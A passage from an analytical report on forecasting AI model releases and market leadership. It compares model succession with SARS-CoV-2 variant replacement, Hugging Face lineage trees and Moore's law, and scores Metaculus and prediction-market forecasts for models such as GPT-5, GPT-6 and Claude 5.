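Capability affects c, but so do price, speed, the developer's capacity to serve customers and the model's release date. The importance of each factor differs between uses, so a forecaster should estimate c separately for uses such as programming and translation, then weight each estimate by that use's share of whatever the forecast measures. Demirer and colleagues found that people paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation, so translation counts for much less in a forecast of spending than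 in a forecast of tokens.

A model's known retirement can matter more than any of these. If a model with a 20% share shuts down and its successor keeps 80% of the customers, the successor gains 16 percentage points, even if it is no better than its rivals.

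## How designed succession differs from succession driven by chance

A developer can announce the date it will switch off an old AI model, but nobody decides when a virus variant will appear or die out. The formula epidemiologists use to describe how one variant replaces another can also describe competition between AI models, but forecasters who borrow it need to know which other features of virus evolution apply to AI.

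| Feature | Virus variants | AI models | Effect on a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Copying errors and mixing of genomes inside infected people | Research and training at a developer | Plans and leaks can reveal a model before its release, but a variant is invisible until somebody sequences it |
| Aim | None | Higher scores, lower costs or new uses | A new flagship will probably beat its predecessor, but a new mutation usually won't help the virus |
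| Inheritance | Nearly the whole genome, usually from one parent | Weights, training data and methods, sometimes from rivals | A useful feature can spread between AI lineages, which shortens leads |
| Timing | Chance | Developers and sometimes governments | Evidence about decisions can improve on the average rate |
| Selection | Transmission and escape from immunity | The developer's choice, then users' needs, budgets and habits | Early growth measures a variant's advantage more directly than a model's |
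| Disappearance | Competitors infect the remaining hosts | Users leave, or the developer ends the service | A retirement notice can date the end of a model's share exactly |

Timing differs less between the two than the table suggests. Scientists had named 58 major groups of SARS-CoV-2 variants by February 2026, according to MacArthur and colleagues. That is about one every five or six weeks since the pandemic began, while record-setting AI models have arrived about every seven and a half weeks (53 days). Forecasters can therefore estimate an average rate for both, and with AI they can sometimes also learn which developer is about to release a model.

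Selection also differs, because a viral variant gradually loses its advantage as it spreads and more people become immune to it, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *SARS-CoV-2 keeps evolving, so must our research efforts*. An AI model doesn't automatically become less useful as more people use it. Its growth advantage usually shrinks for other reasons, such as a rival's release or a price cut.

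### Where Omicron came from

The Omicron variant is a clear example of a successor that nobody could have identified in advance. It appeared in late 2021 with an unusually large number of mutations, and researchers found no close intermediates between it and its nearest known relatives. *Evolution of the SARS‐CoV‐2 omicron variants BA.1 to BA.5* describes three possible origins. The virus could have spread unnoticed in a population with little testing, adapted in an animal before returning to humans, or evolved for months inside one person whose immune system could not clear it.

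*Antigenic evolution of SARS-CoV-2 in immunocompromised hosts* argues that Omicron evolved during a single long infection in one person. An animal origin would require the virus to cross between species twice, and it would not easily explain why Omicron was so good at evading human immunity. If Omicron had evolved in a remote population, similar combinations of mutations should have appeared in places with far more infections. On this account, the person probably caught the virus between March and August 2021.

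Studies of long infections show that the process is possible. Snell, Pickering and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody escape drives emergence of diverse spike haplotypes resembling variants of concern*, followed 23 people with weakened immune systems and infections lasting 39 to 506 days. They sequenced the gene for the spike, the protein that the virus uses to enter cells and the main target of antibodies. In one patient, who had caught an early form of the virus, the spike changed almost as much as that of BA.1, one of the first Omicron variants. But several other patients' viruses acquired none of the mutations that define the major variants, so a long infection doesn't reliably produce a variant like Omicron. We also can't tell from this evidence who Omicron evolved in, if it evolved in a single person.

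Long infections are too common for forecasters to watch them all. Ma and colleagues estimate that they make up 0.1–0.5% of infections, or 100,000 to 500,000 per 100 million people infected. Most new mutations that arise in them never spread to another person, because an infected person passes on only about one to ten virus particles.

The replacement formula needs a starting share for each competitor, so a forecast made before Omicron appeared could not have included it. MacArthur and colleagues chose not to request forecasts of new variants for the US Variant Nowcast Hub because their emergence depends heavily on chance. Ma and colleagues likewise distinguish judging a variant that has appeared from predicting one that hasn't, which is harder because many different mutations could help the virus.

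### The odds of another Omicron

Experts could still estimate the chance of a similar event. In March 2023 the White House asked roughly a dozen of them how likely a highly mutated variant like Omicron was within two years. Goodman and Klein report in *Covid-19 experts say they warned White House* that most answers were between 10% and 20%, and that one expert heard the full range was 5% to 30%. Trevor Bedford, a computational biologist, estimated about 40% for the two years to May 2025.

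Bedford reasoned that there had been one such event in about three and a half years and saw no obvious reason why the rate should have fallen. If events arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in two years is

1 − e^(−2 / 3.5) = 44%

This is close to Bedford's figure. A 40% chance over two years implies one Omicron-like event about every four years, while 15% implies one about every twelve. The record was far too short to show which rate was right, because the usual 95% interval for a count of one includes rates that imply anything from a 1% to a 96% chance over two years. The lower estimates therefore depended largely on judgement. Dan Barouch, an immunologist who answered about 20%, called the number a "gut feeling".

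A candidate appeared within months, when scientists identified BA.2.86 in July 2023. It descended from an early Omicron variant and differed from the dominant variant by more than 30 spike mutations. That September, *‘Pirola’ BA.2.86 may not be a ‘black swan’ event like Omicron* (Prater, 2023) reported that experts were more worried about what might evolve from BA.2.86 than about the variant itself. Their worry was justified, because BA.2.86 gained one more spike mutation and gave rise to JN.1, which became dominant worldwide.

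Whether BA.2.86 counts as another Omicron depends on what was forecast. *NTD Remodeling in the SARS-CoV-2 BA.3.2 Variant May Influence Spike Stability* treats it as the second major shift in the virus's evolution, so a forecast about mutations arguably came true. But Stars and Stripes (2023) said the forecast was of an outbreak that would rival Omicron's wave of illness, which probably did not happen. If the event happened, the result favours a forecast of 40% over one of 15% by a factor of 2.7, and if it didn't, the result favours the lower forecast by a factor of 1.4, so neither result is strong evidence. Forecasts of a "step change" in AI can be just as ambiguous.

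The number of new mutations in a variant is also a poor guide to how widely it will spread. BA.3.2, which scientists first detected in November 2024, has 39 spike mutations that its ancestor BA.3 lacked. A year later it made up only 1.7% of the world's sequenced samples, according to *Altered infectivity, cell-cell fusion, and immune evasion of SARS-CoV-2 BA.3.2 and LP.8.1*. *Identification and genomic characterization of BA.3.2* notes that hundreds of sequences from other lineages had a similarly large number of mutations but never spread internationally. An AI developer can test a model and abandon it before release, so the public sees far fewer failures.

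BA.3.2 also shows that a lineage can seem extinct when it isn't. BA.3 had stopped circulating in 2022, two years before its descendant turned up. Open-weight models can return more easily, because anyone who has kept a copy can train it further.

### Family trees of open-weight models

Developers on Hugging Face often record which model they started from, so researchers can measure how AI models change from one generation to the next. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the site and linked them into family trees. In its main comparison, a fine-tuned model is the child of the model its developer started from, and models with the same parent are siblings.

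The researchers used each model's metadata as a stand-in for DNA. This is the structured text that lists such things as a model's licence, languages and task. They turned each text into a list of numbers, one per term. A term's number was higher if the text used it often and lower if many other models' texts also used it. For two such lists, v₁ and v₂,

similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| × |v₂|)

The result is 1 if two texts use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they have no terms in common. Models from one family were much more alike than random pairs, but siblings were more like each other than like their parent. Five other versions of the measure, some using the models' written documentation, gave broadly the same results.

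Random mutation, by contrast, would make a child more like its parent than like its siblings. If each child changes a particular trait with probability m, independently of its siblings, it matches its parent with probability 1 − m. If the trait can change in many ways, two siblings will rarely match unless neither has changed, which has probability (1 − m)². With m at 0.2, a child matches its parent 80% of the time and a given sibling about 64% of the time.

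Now suppose that every change goes in the same direction, for example to the same new licence. Siblings also match when both have changed:

chance that siblings match = (1 − m)² + m²

This is larger than 1 − m only if m is above one half. With m at 0.8, a child matches its parent 20% of the time and its sibling 68% of the time. Siblings that resemble each other more than they resemble their parent are therefore a sign of fast, directed change.

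The direction of change is clearer in individual traits. The licence changed in 15% of parent–child pairs, and 84% of those changes followed a single ordering of the 20 most common licences. Random changes would fit such an ordering only about half the time. Developers mostly moved from restrictive licences, such as the one for Google's Gemma models, to permissive ones, sometimes apparently against the parent's terms. The model's task changed in 23% of pairs, and 95% of those changes followed a single ordering of tasks. Fine-tuned models also tended to list fewer languages than their parents, most often just English.

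These rates are well below one half, so licences and tasks alone probably don't explain why siblings are so alike. Software that fills in a new model's page may be part of the explanation, since about 30% of derived models have documentation labelled as automatically generated. Large families also strongly influence the average, because a parent with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs of siblings. The study is good evidence that developers change models' descriptions in similar ways, but weaker evidence that the models' abilities change in similar ways.

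A base model's existing fine-tuned versions are a better guide to the description of its next fine-tuned version than the base model itself. This doesn't apply to frontier releases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish family trees for their closed models, and a newly trained base model has no recorded parent. Laufer and colleagues even had to treat two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as unrelated. The most important difference is that fine-tuning usually adapts a model to a particular use, while a frontier developer is trying to beat the best existing score. Forecasters can't use the Hugging Face trees to predict the size or timing of the next such gain.

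Even a model's recorded parents may be wrong, because developers report them voluntarily and nobody checks. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) tried to identify parents from the models' behaviour. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training examples, and its children inherit some of that increase. In tests on 25 small family trees of models, the method found the right parent 74% of the time when it could use the training examples, compared with at most 17% for guessing. Children can also inherit weaknesses, so a security flaw in a popular base model is a reason to expect the same flaw in its descendants.

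### Copying between lineages

If two variants of a virus infect the same person, they can produce a new virus with part of its genome from each, which biologists call recombination. The XBB variant arose this way from two Omicron lineages. *Imprinted SARS-CoV-2 humoral immunity induces convergent Omicron RBD evolution* (Cao, Jian and colleagues, 2022) tested 50 variants and found that XBB was among the best at evading antibodies.

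Model merging is the closest equivalent in AI. A developer combines the weights of two or more models, which usually need to have the same internal design. Laufer and colleagues found that merges were much rarer than fine-tuned models. If merging becomes common, they expect almost all the models on Hugging Face could become connected in one network. Forecasters would then find it harder to treat lineages as separate competitors.

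Distillation can cross between lineages more easily because a developer trains one model on another's answers, which doesn't require the other model's weights or the same design. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had trained on R1's answers. These versions started from Qwen's or Llama's weights but got much of their reasoning skill from R1.

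Methods spread most easily, because researchers can learn them from papers, from new colleagues or by studying a rival's product. R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. A virus, by contrast, can gain another variant's useful mutation only if it evolves the same change independently or infects the same host as that variant.

Because developers copy each other, one developer's lead is a poor basis for a long forecast. If a jump in capability comes from a method that others can learn, rivals will probably make a similar jump within months. Copying also helps explain why open-weight models can stay a fairly steady distance behind the frontier. Their lag could grow if leading developers published less or kept their best models internal for longer, since followers would then have less to copy.

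### When evolution repeats itself

Virus evolution is more predictable than its random mutations suggest. Cao and colleagues found 12 positions in the part of the coronavirus spike protein that attaches to human cells where at least five fast-growing Omicron lineages had mutated independently. The mutations arose at random, but people's immunity gave the same ones an advantage in each lineage.

The researchers traced this to the antibodies of people who had caught an Omicron variant after vaccination. These infections mostly reactivated immune cells that had developed in response to the original virus. After infection with the BA.5 variant, people's effective antibodies targeted fewer parts of the spike, so a few mutations were enough to evade many of them. Using laboratory measurements of how mutations affected thousands of antibodies, the researchers calculated which changes would help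 BA.5 most. Positions 346 and 444 stood out, and BA.5's descendants had also mutated most often there. But many of those descendants had already appeared, so the calculation partly explained known results.

*Parallel HIV-1 fitness landscapes shape viral dynamics in humans and macaques* found that HIV evolved along similar paths in different hosts when it started from the same strain, and concluded that viral evolution may be predictable, at least over short periods.

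Longer forecasts are harder because the effect of a mutation can depend on the mutations a virus already has. Taylor and Starr (2026), in *Deep mutational scanning of recent SARS-CoV-2 variants highlights changing amino acid preferences*, found that the preferred amino acid keeps changing at some of the positions that mutate most often. A forecaster might therefore correctly predict where the next variant will mutate but not which amino acid will become common there. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of adapting pathogens and host immunity* reports few signs that seasonal influenza variants consistently keep becoming more common once they have begun to.

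AI developers also respond to similar pressures, which is why several turned to reasoning models and coding agents at about the same time. As with virus evolution, a forecaster could have predicted the spread of such models without knowing whose would be best.

Chance also plays a large part in designed succession. A company can't decide when its research will produce a discovery, and a training run can disappoint, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. A larger training run doesn't guarantee a better model either, as the comparison of Grok 4 with GPT-5 showed. But developers can discard a bad result and try again before the public sees it.

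Computer chips show how much a designed technology can depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, calculated that the number of components on a chip had risen about 65,000-fold since 1960. Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, gives Moore's breakdown:

65,000 ≈ 32 (denser components) × 20 (larger chips) × 100 (cleverness)

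Moore thought cleverness could add no more than another factor of four, so he slowed his forecast from a doubling every year to one every two years. The industry improved its chips faster than he expected, and memory chips went on to double about every 18 months.

### A forecast that helped set the pace

Moore's forecast may also have influenced the progress it predicted. Flamm argues that chipmakers planned around Moore's law because they expected their competitors to do so. A slower schedule might have been more profitable if everyone had adopted it, but no company wanted to fall behind.

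In the 1990s the American industry turned this shared expectation into a formal plan. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes how about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in November 1992 to draw up a 15-year roadmap. The roadmap listed what each generation of chips would need, so that makers of materials and equipment could prepare in time. For the 1994 edition, the organisers assumed that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but nobody could agree on how progress would slow. Companies then used the roadmap to set their development plans and investment priorities.

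The industry soon got ahead of the roadmap. The table compares the dates given in 1992 for three generations, identified by the size of their smallest features, with the years they arrived.

| Feature size | 1992 roadmap | Actual year | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 micrometres | 1998 | 1997 | 1 |
| 0.18 micrometres | 2001 | 1999 | 2 |
| 0.12 micrometres (0.13 in practice) | 2004 | 2001 | 3 |

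The roadmap had assumed a new generation every three years, but companies were introducing one every two. Its 1997 edition adopted the faster pace for the next generation. The 1999 edition called for a return to a slower cycle, but the industry ignored it. Companies seem to have treated the roadmap's pace as a minimum, so it was more effective at speeding them up than at slowing them down.

Its influence is hard to separate from other causes. Flamm points out that competition from South Korea and Taiwan was growing at the same time, which gave American companies good reason to hurry anyway. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) argues that Moore and close associates promoted Moore's law and set up the roadmaps to control the pace of innovation, which helped Intel because it relied on other companies for materials and equipment. The technology magazine Bits&Chips argues instead that such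 progress is inherent in the technologies, although society may affect its speed, and notes that solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing have also improved exponentially. These views are compatible if physics and engineering limited how fast chips could improve and shared expectations affected how close companies came to that limit.

AI forecasts could have a similar effect, but there is much less evidence for it. AI developers also watch their rivals closely and have to order chips and data centres long before they use them. A forecast that the frontier will rise 14 points a year could therefore persuade a company to invest enough to keep up. Forecasts could also change release dates. In the earlier example of two developers choosing whether to release now or wait, a widely believed forecast of an early release could lead both to release early.

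However, AI developers have no joint roadmap that assigns dates to each part of the work. Chipmakers could coordinate so openly partly because a 1984 US law gave registered research groups a partial exemption from antitrust rules. An ECI score is also a much vaguer target than a feature size, because a supplier can't work out from it what to build. For now, AI forecasts are public expectations that companies may or may not use in their plans, as Moore's law was at first.

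To test whether forecasts influence AI progress, researchers would need to check whether companies changed their budgets or schedules after a prominent forecast. Without such evidence, a forecaster can't tell whether a steady trend reflects what is technically possible or what companies chose to aim for. A trend that depends on companies' expectations could break if they stopped believing in it, even if the technology could still improve at the same rate.

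## How accurate forecasts of releases and leaders have been

Many forecasts give a date or a winner, so anyone can check them afterwards. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines people's estimates of release dates. On Polymarket and Kalshi, traders bet real money on when a model will come out and which company will lead. Manifold is similar but mostly uses play money.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score for a date is the number of days between the forecast and the outcome. For a probability, it is usually the Brier score, as in the tests of virus-variant forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. A forecast of 80% therefore scores

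if the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

if it does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so a higher average is worse than giving no opinion. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of forecasting research, cites scores of 0.09 to 0.10 for one set of forecasts, but easy questions also produce low scores. The fairest test compares a forecast with a simple baseline for the same question, such as assuming that the usual gap between releases will repeat or that the current leader will stay ahead.

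### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the final median forecasts on two Metaculus questions were seven and five days late. The median was 14 August on *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023), which had about 1,200 forecasters, and 12 August on *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024), which had 113. The small errors are less impressive because forecasters could keep updating until the launch. The date was much harder to predict when the questions opened, in March 2023 and March 2024.

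Earlier bets were less accurate. In early 2025, a trader's order for May 2025 on Manifold's *When will GPT 5 be released?* was filled at 60%. GPT-5 was not released that month, which gives the bet a Brier score of 0.36. The expected date seems to have slipped by about three months between early 2025 and August, although one small bet is weak evidence of what most people thought.

Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) shows how much a deadline can matter. GPT-5 came out a week after the deadline, so the market resolved No and traders who had bet on Yes lost their whole stake. A forecaster who had named 31 July as the most likely release date would have been only a week off.

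GPT-3 came out in June 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, 33 months later. Assuming the same gap before GPT-5 would have given a forecast of December 2025, about four months too late. Metaculus's final medians were much more accurate than this baseline, but the baseline could have been calculated on the day GPT-4 came out. A fair comparison would use the Metaculus median from that day.

### GPT-6

Forecasts for GPT-6 are a better test because several date from long before the launch. *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025) opened on Metaculus two weeks after GPT-5 came out. The table shows how the median forecast moved that autumn, with approximate dates, and how far each forecast was from the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026.

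| Forecast made | Forecasters | Median | Range | Days too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15 | 6 May 2027 | 11 November 2026 to 29 January 2028 | 245 |
| October 2025 | 16 | 9 March 2027 | 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027 | 187 |
| November 2025 | 17 | 27 May 2027 | 27 October 2026 to 16 November 2027 | 266 |

Astra came out 23 days before the earliest of the three ranges began. Metaculus usually shows the middle half of the combined forecast, so about half of outcomes should fall outside such a range. This miss is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than missing a 90% range would be, and the three forecasts count as one miss because they concern the same event. With so few forecasters, the median could also move by 79 days in about a month.

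All three medians were still more accurate than the usual-gap baseline. GPT-5 came 877 days after GPT-4, and another 877 days would have put GPT-6 on 1 January 2028, 485 days after its actual release. Metaculus forecasters correctly expected a shorter gap, but the actual gap of 392 days was even shorter than they expected.

Traders made the opposite mistake, expecting the launch too early. In December 2025 they gave a 49% chance that GPT-6 would launch by the end of June 2026, according to Kubinec, in *Prediction markets*. That implies a median date of about 1 July, which was roughly two months early but much closer than Metaculus's. The traders did worse than Metaculus on whether the launch would happen by the end of June. They scored 0.24, while the ranges on Metaculus implied a chance below 25% and so a score below 0.07.

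Prices became more accurate as the deadline approached. PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026) shows that the price for June had fallen to 21% by 24 March 2026, a forecast that scores 0.04. On the same day, traders gave GPT-5.5 a 58% chance of release by 30 April and an 89% chance by 30 June. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, so both forecasts favoured the correct outcome, though the later deadline was much easier to predict.

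### Claude 5 and the importance of names

After an identifier for an unreleased model leaked, Polymarket traders at one point gave an 86% chance that Anthropic would release "Claude 5" by 31 March 2026. A week before the deadline, the price had fallen to 3.6%, with nearly $1 million traded. The contract resolved No, and Orrery's *Will Claude 5 be released by May 31, 2026?* listed the March contract at zero in April. The 86% forecast has a Brier score of 0.74, one of the worst scores discussed here.

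The leak may have been good evidence that Anthropic was about to release something. The company launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, but that name didn't satisfy the contract. Traders had to predict the model's name as well as its release, and a model identifier can change before launch.

Assuming the usual gap between releases gave a better forecast than the traders' 86%. Claude 3 came out in early 2024 and Claude 4 about 15 months later, in May 2025, so the same gap would have put the next release in August 2026. That was two months later than Claude Fable 5's launch on 9 June, but it correctly implied that March was too soon. This case shows how easily traders can give a vivid clue such as a leak too much weight compared with a company's usual pace, though one case doesn't show that leaks are useless.

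The next day, traders priced a Claude 5 release by 30 June at 100%, so they accepted Fable 5 as Claude 5. Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released by June 30?* lists that contract alongside one on whether Anthropic would release "a Claude Mythos model" by 9 June, which also stood at 100%. In August, Kalshi traders gave only a 17% chance that Anthropic would publicly release Mythos before 2027, according to Lance's *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026). The two Mythos prices don't conflict if the first contract accepted Fable 5, or Mythos 5's restricted launch, and the second required public access to Mythos itself. A forecaster who compared only the contracts' titles would have thought one group of traders was badly wrong.

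A model's release date can also depend on what kind of access counts as a release. Polymarket's GPT-5 contract excluded private access, while Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st, 2026?* required only commercial access for some users. Since OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations first, its release date could be several days later under a rule like Polymarket's than under Manifold's.

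### How the markets on the best model work

A contract on the leading company pays $1 if that company has the top model at a set time, and nothing otherwise. A price of 68 cents therefore implies roughly a 68% chance. Traders can sell before the result, so some bet on the next price change rather than on which company will win.

Prices are only approximate probabilities. On 24 March 2026, Polymarket's prices for the four main contenders at the end of June added up to 116%. Scaling them to total 100% lowers Anthropic's from 57% to 49%. Prices also tend not to reach 100%, because a trader who pays 99.9 cents ties up money to gain a tenth of a cent.

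Kalshi and Polymarket both use Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between anonymous answers. Arena can adjust its ratings for style, such as an answer's length and layout, but the contracts use the unadjusted ratings. Kalshi checks the ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on the last day of the period and Polymarket at noon, so their winners could differ if the leader changes between the two checks.

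In the monthly markets, Polymarket traders bet on a company, while Kalshi traders bet on a named model. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists the results from August 2025 to October 2026. In three of the final four months, Anthropic or Google won on Polymarket with a model that Kalshi hadn't listed, so every model that Kalshi traders could bet on lost.

The choice of ranking has an even larger effect. OpenAI led the ECI from 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026 but won none of those 15 months on Polymarket. A forecaster who correctly predicted which company had the most capable model on the ECI could have lost money every month. These markets show how well people predict Arena rankings, which is weaker evidence of how well they predict capability.

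### The 2025 contract

In November 2024, when Kalshi opened a contract on the best model at the end of 2025, traders expected OpenAI to win. Kubinec writes that xAI's Grok rose to 35% for two weeks in March, around the release of Grok 3, passing OpenAI and Google. Google then gained slowly. Its price jumped to more than 91% shortly after it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on 31 December.

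Google was below 35% in March, so the forecast for its contract then scores worse than 0.42. The late November forecast scores better than 0.01. Most of that improvement came after the winning model was public, when traders only had to predict that nobody would overtake it in the next few weeks. But Google had become the favourite before Gemini 3 came out, so traders did show some foresight.

Traders could also misread models that were already out. After GPT-5's launch in August 2025, the day trader Foster McCoy noticed that people had misunderstood a ranking that seemed to favour the model, according to Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025). McCoy bought Google contracts for that month at about 40 cents and sold them for 87 cents within hours, and Google went on to win. The same week, posts by Elon Musk praising Grok sent Grok's price up more than 500%,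 but almost all of the rise soon disappeared.

### The unresolved 2026 contract

Kalshi's contract for 2026 will not resolve until 31 December. The table shows its prices during the year. Octagon AI (2026) recorded the February prices, and those for April come from Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*

| 2026 | Claude | Gemini | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 21% | 48% | 14% | 19% |
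| 24 March | 48% | 26% | 14% | 11% |
| April | 51% | 26% | 15% | – |
| 14 August | 66% | – | 14.5% | 9% |

The largest change came around the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Octagon AI found that in a related market, on which companies would have a top-ranked model during the year, Anthropic's price rose from 43% to 85% the day after the launch. As in 2025, traders reacted quickly to a strong model but had not anticipated it.

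By August the prices of the three leading contenders implied a combined chance of only about 10% for everyone else, including Google, which now looks too low. On 24 November three Gemini 4 models were at the top of Arena's text ranking, led by Carbon with 1,539 points, and Polymarket traders gave Google a 97% chance of finishing November in first place. The 97% applies only to November, and a single release from Anthropic or OpenAI could change the leader in December.

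The accuracy of the Claude contract's forecast won't be known until 31 December. If Google is still first then, the forecast's score will have worsened from 0.23 in March to 0.44 in August. If Anthropic has retaken the lead, the score will have improved from 0.27 to 0.11 over the same months.

Kalshi traders are also betting on which company will lead the coding ranking of LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly changes its questions, at the end of 2026. In late August they put Anthropic's chance at nearly 60%, while a panel of eight forecasters gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 37%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). The panel gave a 9.5% chance that the winner would be a company Kalshi had not listed, in which case all nine of Kalshi's contracts would pay nothing. One unlisted company, Abacus.AI, was already in fifth place with a modified version of Kimi K3.

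### Whether traders beat "the current leader stays"

On Polymarket, the previous month's winner won again in 12 of the 14 months from September 2025 to October 2026. Anthropic replaced Google in February, and Google replaced Anthropic in October. A forecaster who gave the previous winner an 86% chance every month would have scored 0.12 on average. That score is slightly too favorable, because nobody knew in advance that 86% was the right figure.

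Individual models kept the lead less often than companies did. From September 2025 to June 2026, the previous month's winning model on Kalshi won again in seven of the ten months, while the previous month's winning company on Polymarket won again in nine. One of the model changes was only from the ordinary version of Opus 4.6 to its "thinking" version.

Judging whether traders beat the 0.12 baseline would require their prices from the start of all 14 months, and nobody appears to have published that comparison. A few prices allow a rougher check. The October figures come from *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026), and the Brier scores are for the favourite's contract.

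| Price date | Period ending | Favourite | Latest monthly winner | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | March 2026 | Google, 74% | Google | Anthropic | 0.55 |
| December 2025 | June 2026 | Google, 65% | Google | Anthropic | 0.42 |
| 24 March 2026 | June 2026 | Anthropic, 57% | Anthropic | Anthropic | 0.19 |
| 13 October 2026 | October 2026 | Google, 70% | Anthropic | Google | 0.09 |

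Traders' average Brier score was 0.31, better than the 0.75 from being certain that the latest winner would win again but worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The four prices happened to appear in news reports, so they aren't a fair sample, and both large errors came from Anthropic's rise in February. Still, the favourite was the latest winner in three of the four cases.

October was the exception, and the traders were right about it. But Google's partners already had Gemini 4 Argon by then, so traders may only have been following the current ranking. Their advantage over the baseline seems to come mainly from noticing a new model before the month ends, and little evidence suggests that they can predict a release months ahead.

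Some of these prices also reflect very little trading. A copy of Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* from mid-June shows Anthropic at 67%, with only $11,583 traded across all companies. Traders had put $8.7 million into Kalshi's equivalent contract by August, so its price deserves more weight. But a large volume doesn't guarantee sensible prices. In December 2025 Polymarket traders gave Anthropic a 36% chance of being bought by another company within about a year, which Kubinec took as a sign that these markets "may not be the most rational".

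### Doubleword's date for open models

Doubleword forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but closed models were still ahead on that date. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

The forecast extrapolated open models' lag behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index. That lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, but a straight-line trend does not stop at zero. If it had continued, open models would have been ahead by January and further ahead every month after that, so the method needed some reason to expect open models to catch up.

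Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, offered the date partly as a joke and explained why it was unreliable. Repeating the calculation on 18 benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. The lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two on coding, but had grown moderately on most other tests. The baseline forecast of an unchanged lag therefore clearly beat the extrapolation. Dborin had published both in the same post, about six months before the date.

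### Traders with inside information

Some market prices may have been accurate because some traders already knew the answer. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to Drew in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Kubinec doubted that anyone at OpenAI would risk a valuable job for a few thousand dollars.

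Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that OpenAI fired an employee over insider trading on prediction markets, but did not disclose who it was or what they had bet on. The data company Unusual Whales also flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, dating back to March 2023. Some were bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and of OpenAI's video generator, Sora.

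Thirteen accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's web browser, and all of them had opened within 40 hours of the announcement, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The pattern is suspicious but doesn't prove that the traders had inside information. Unusual Whales looked at factors such as account age, trading history and bet size, and someone who had found a public clue could look much the same. Rishab Jain, a Harvard student, searched for such clues to new Gemini models in the public code behind Google's products and had won $3,500 by August 2025.

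Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading hurts other traders but should make prices more accurate, which helps people who only want a forecast. This is probably true just before a launch, but an insider's bet placed 40 hours ahead doesn't help someone planning for the next quarter. Insider trading also makes the record harder to interpret, because a good score may reflect a leaked date rather than outsiders' ability to predict it.

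Kubinec reports that Google and Anthropic run internal markets where employees bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project. Outsiders can't see the prices in these markets, so they can't check whether the people closest to a release predict it better than others do.
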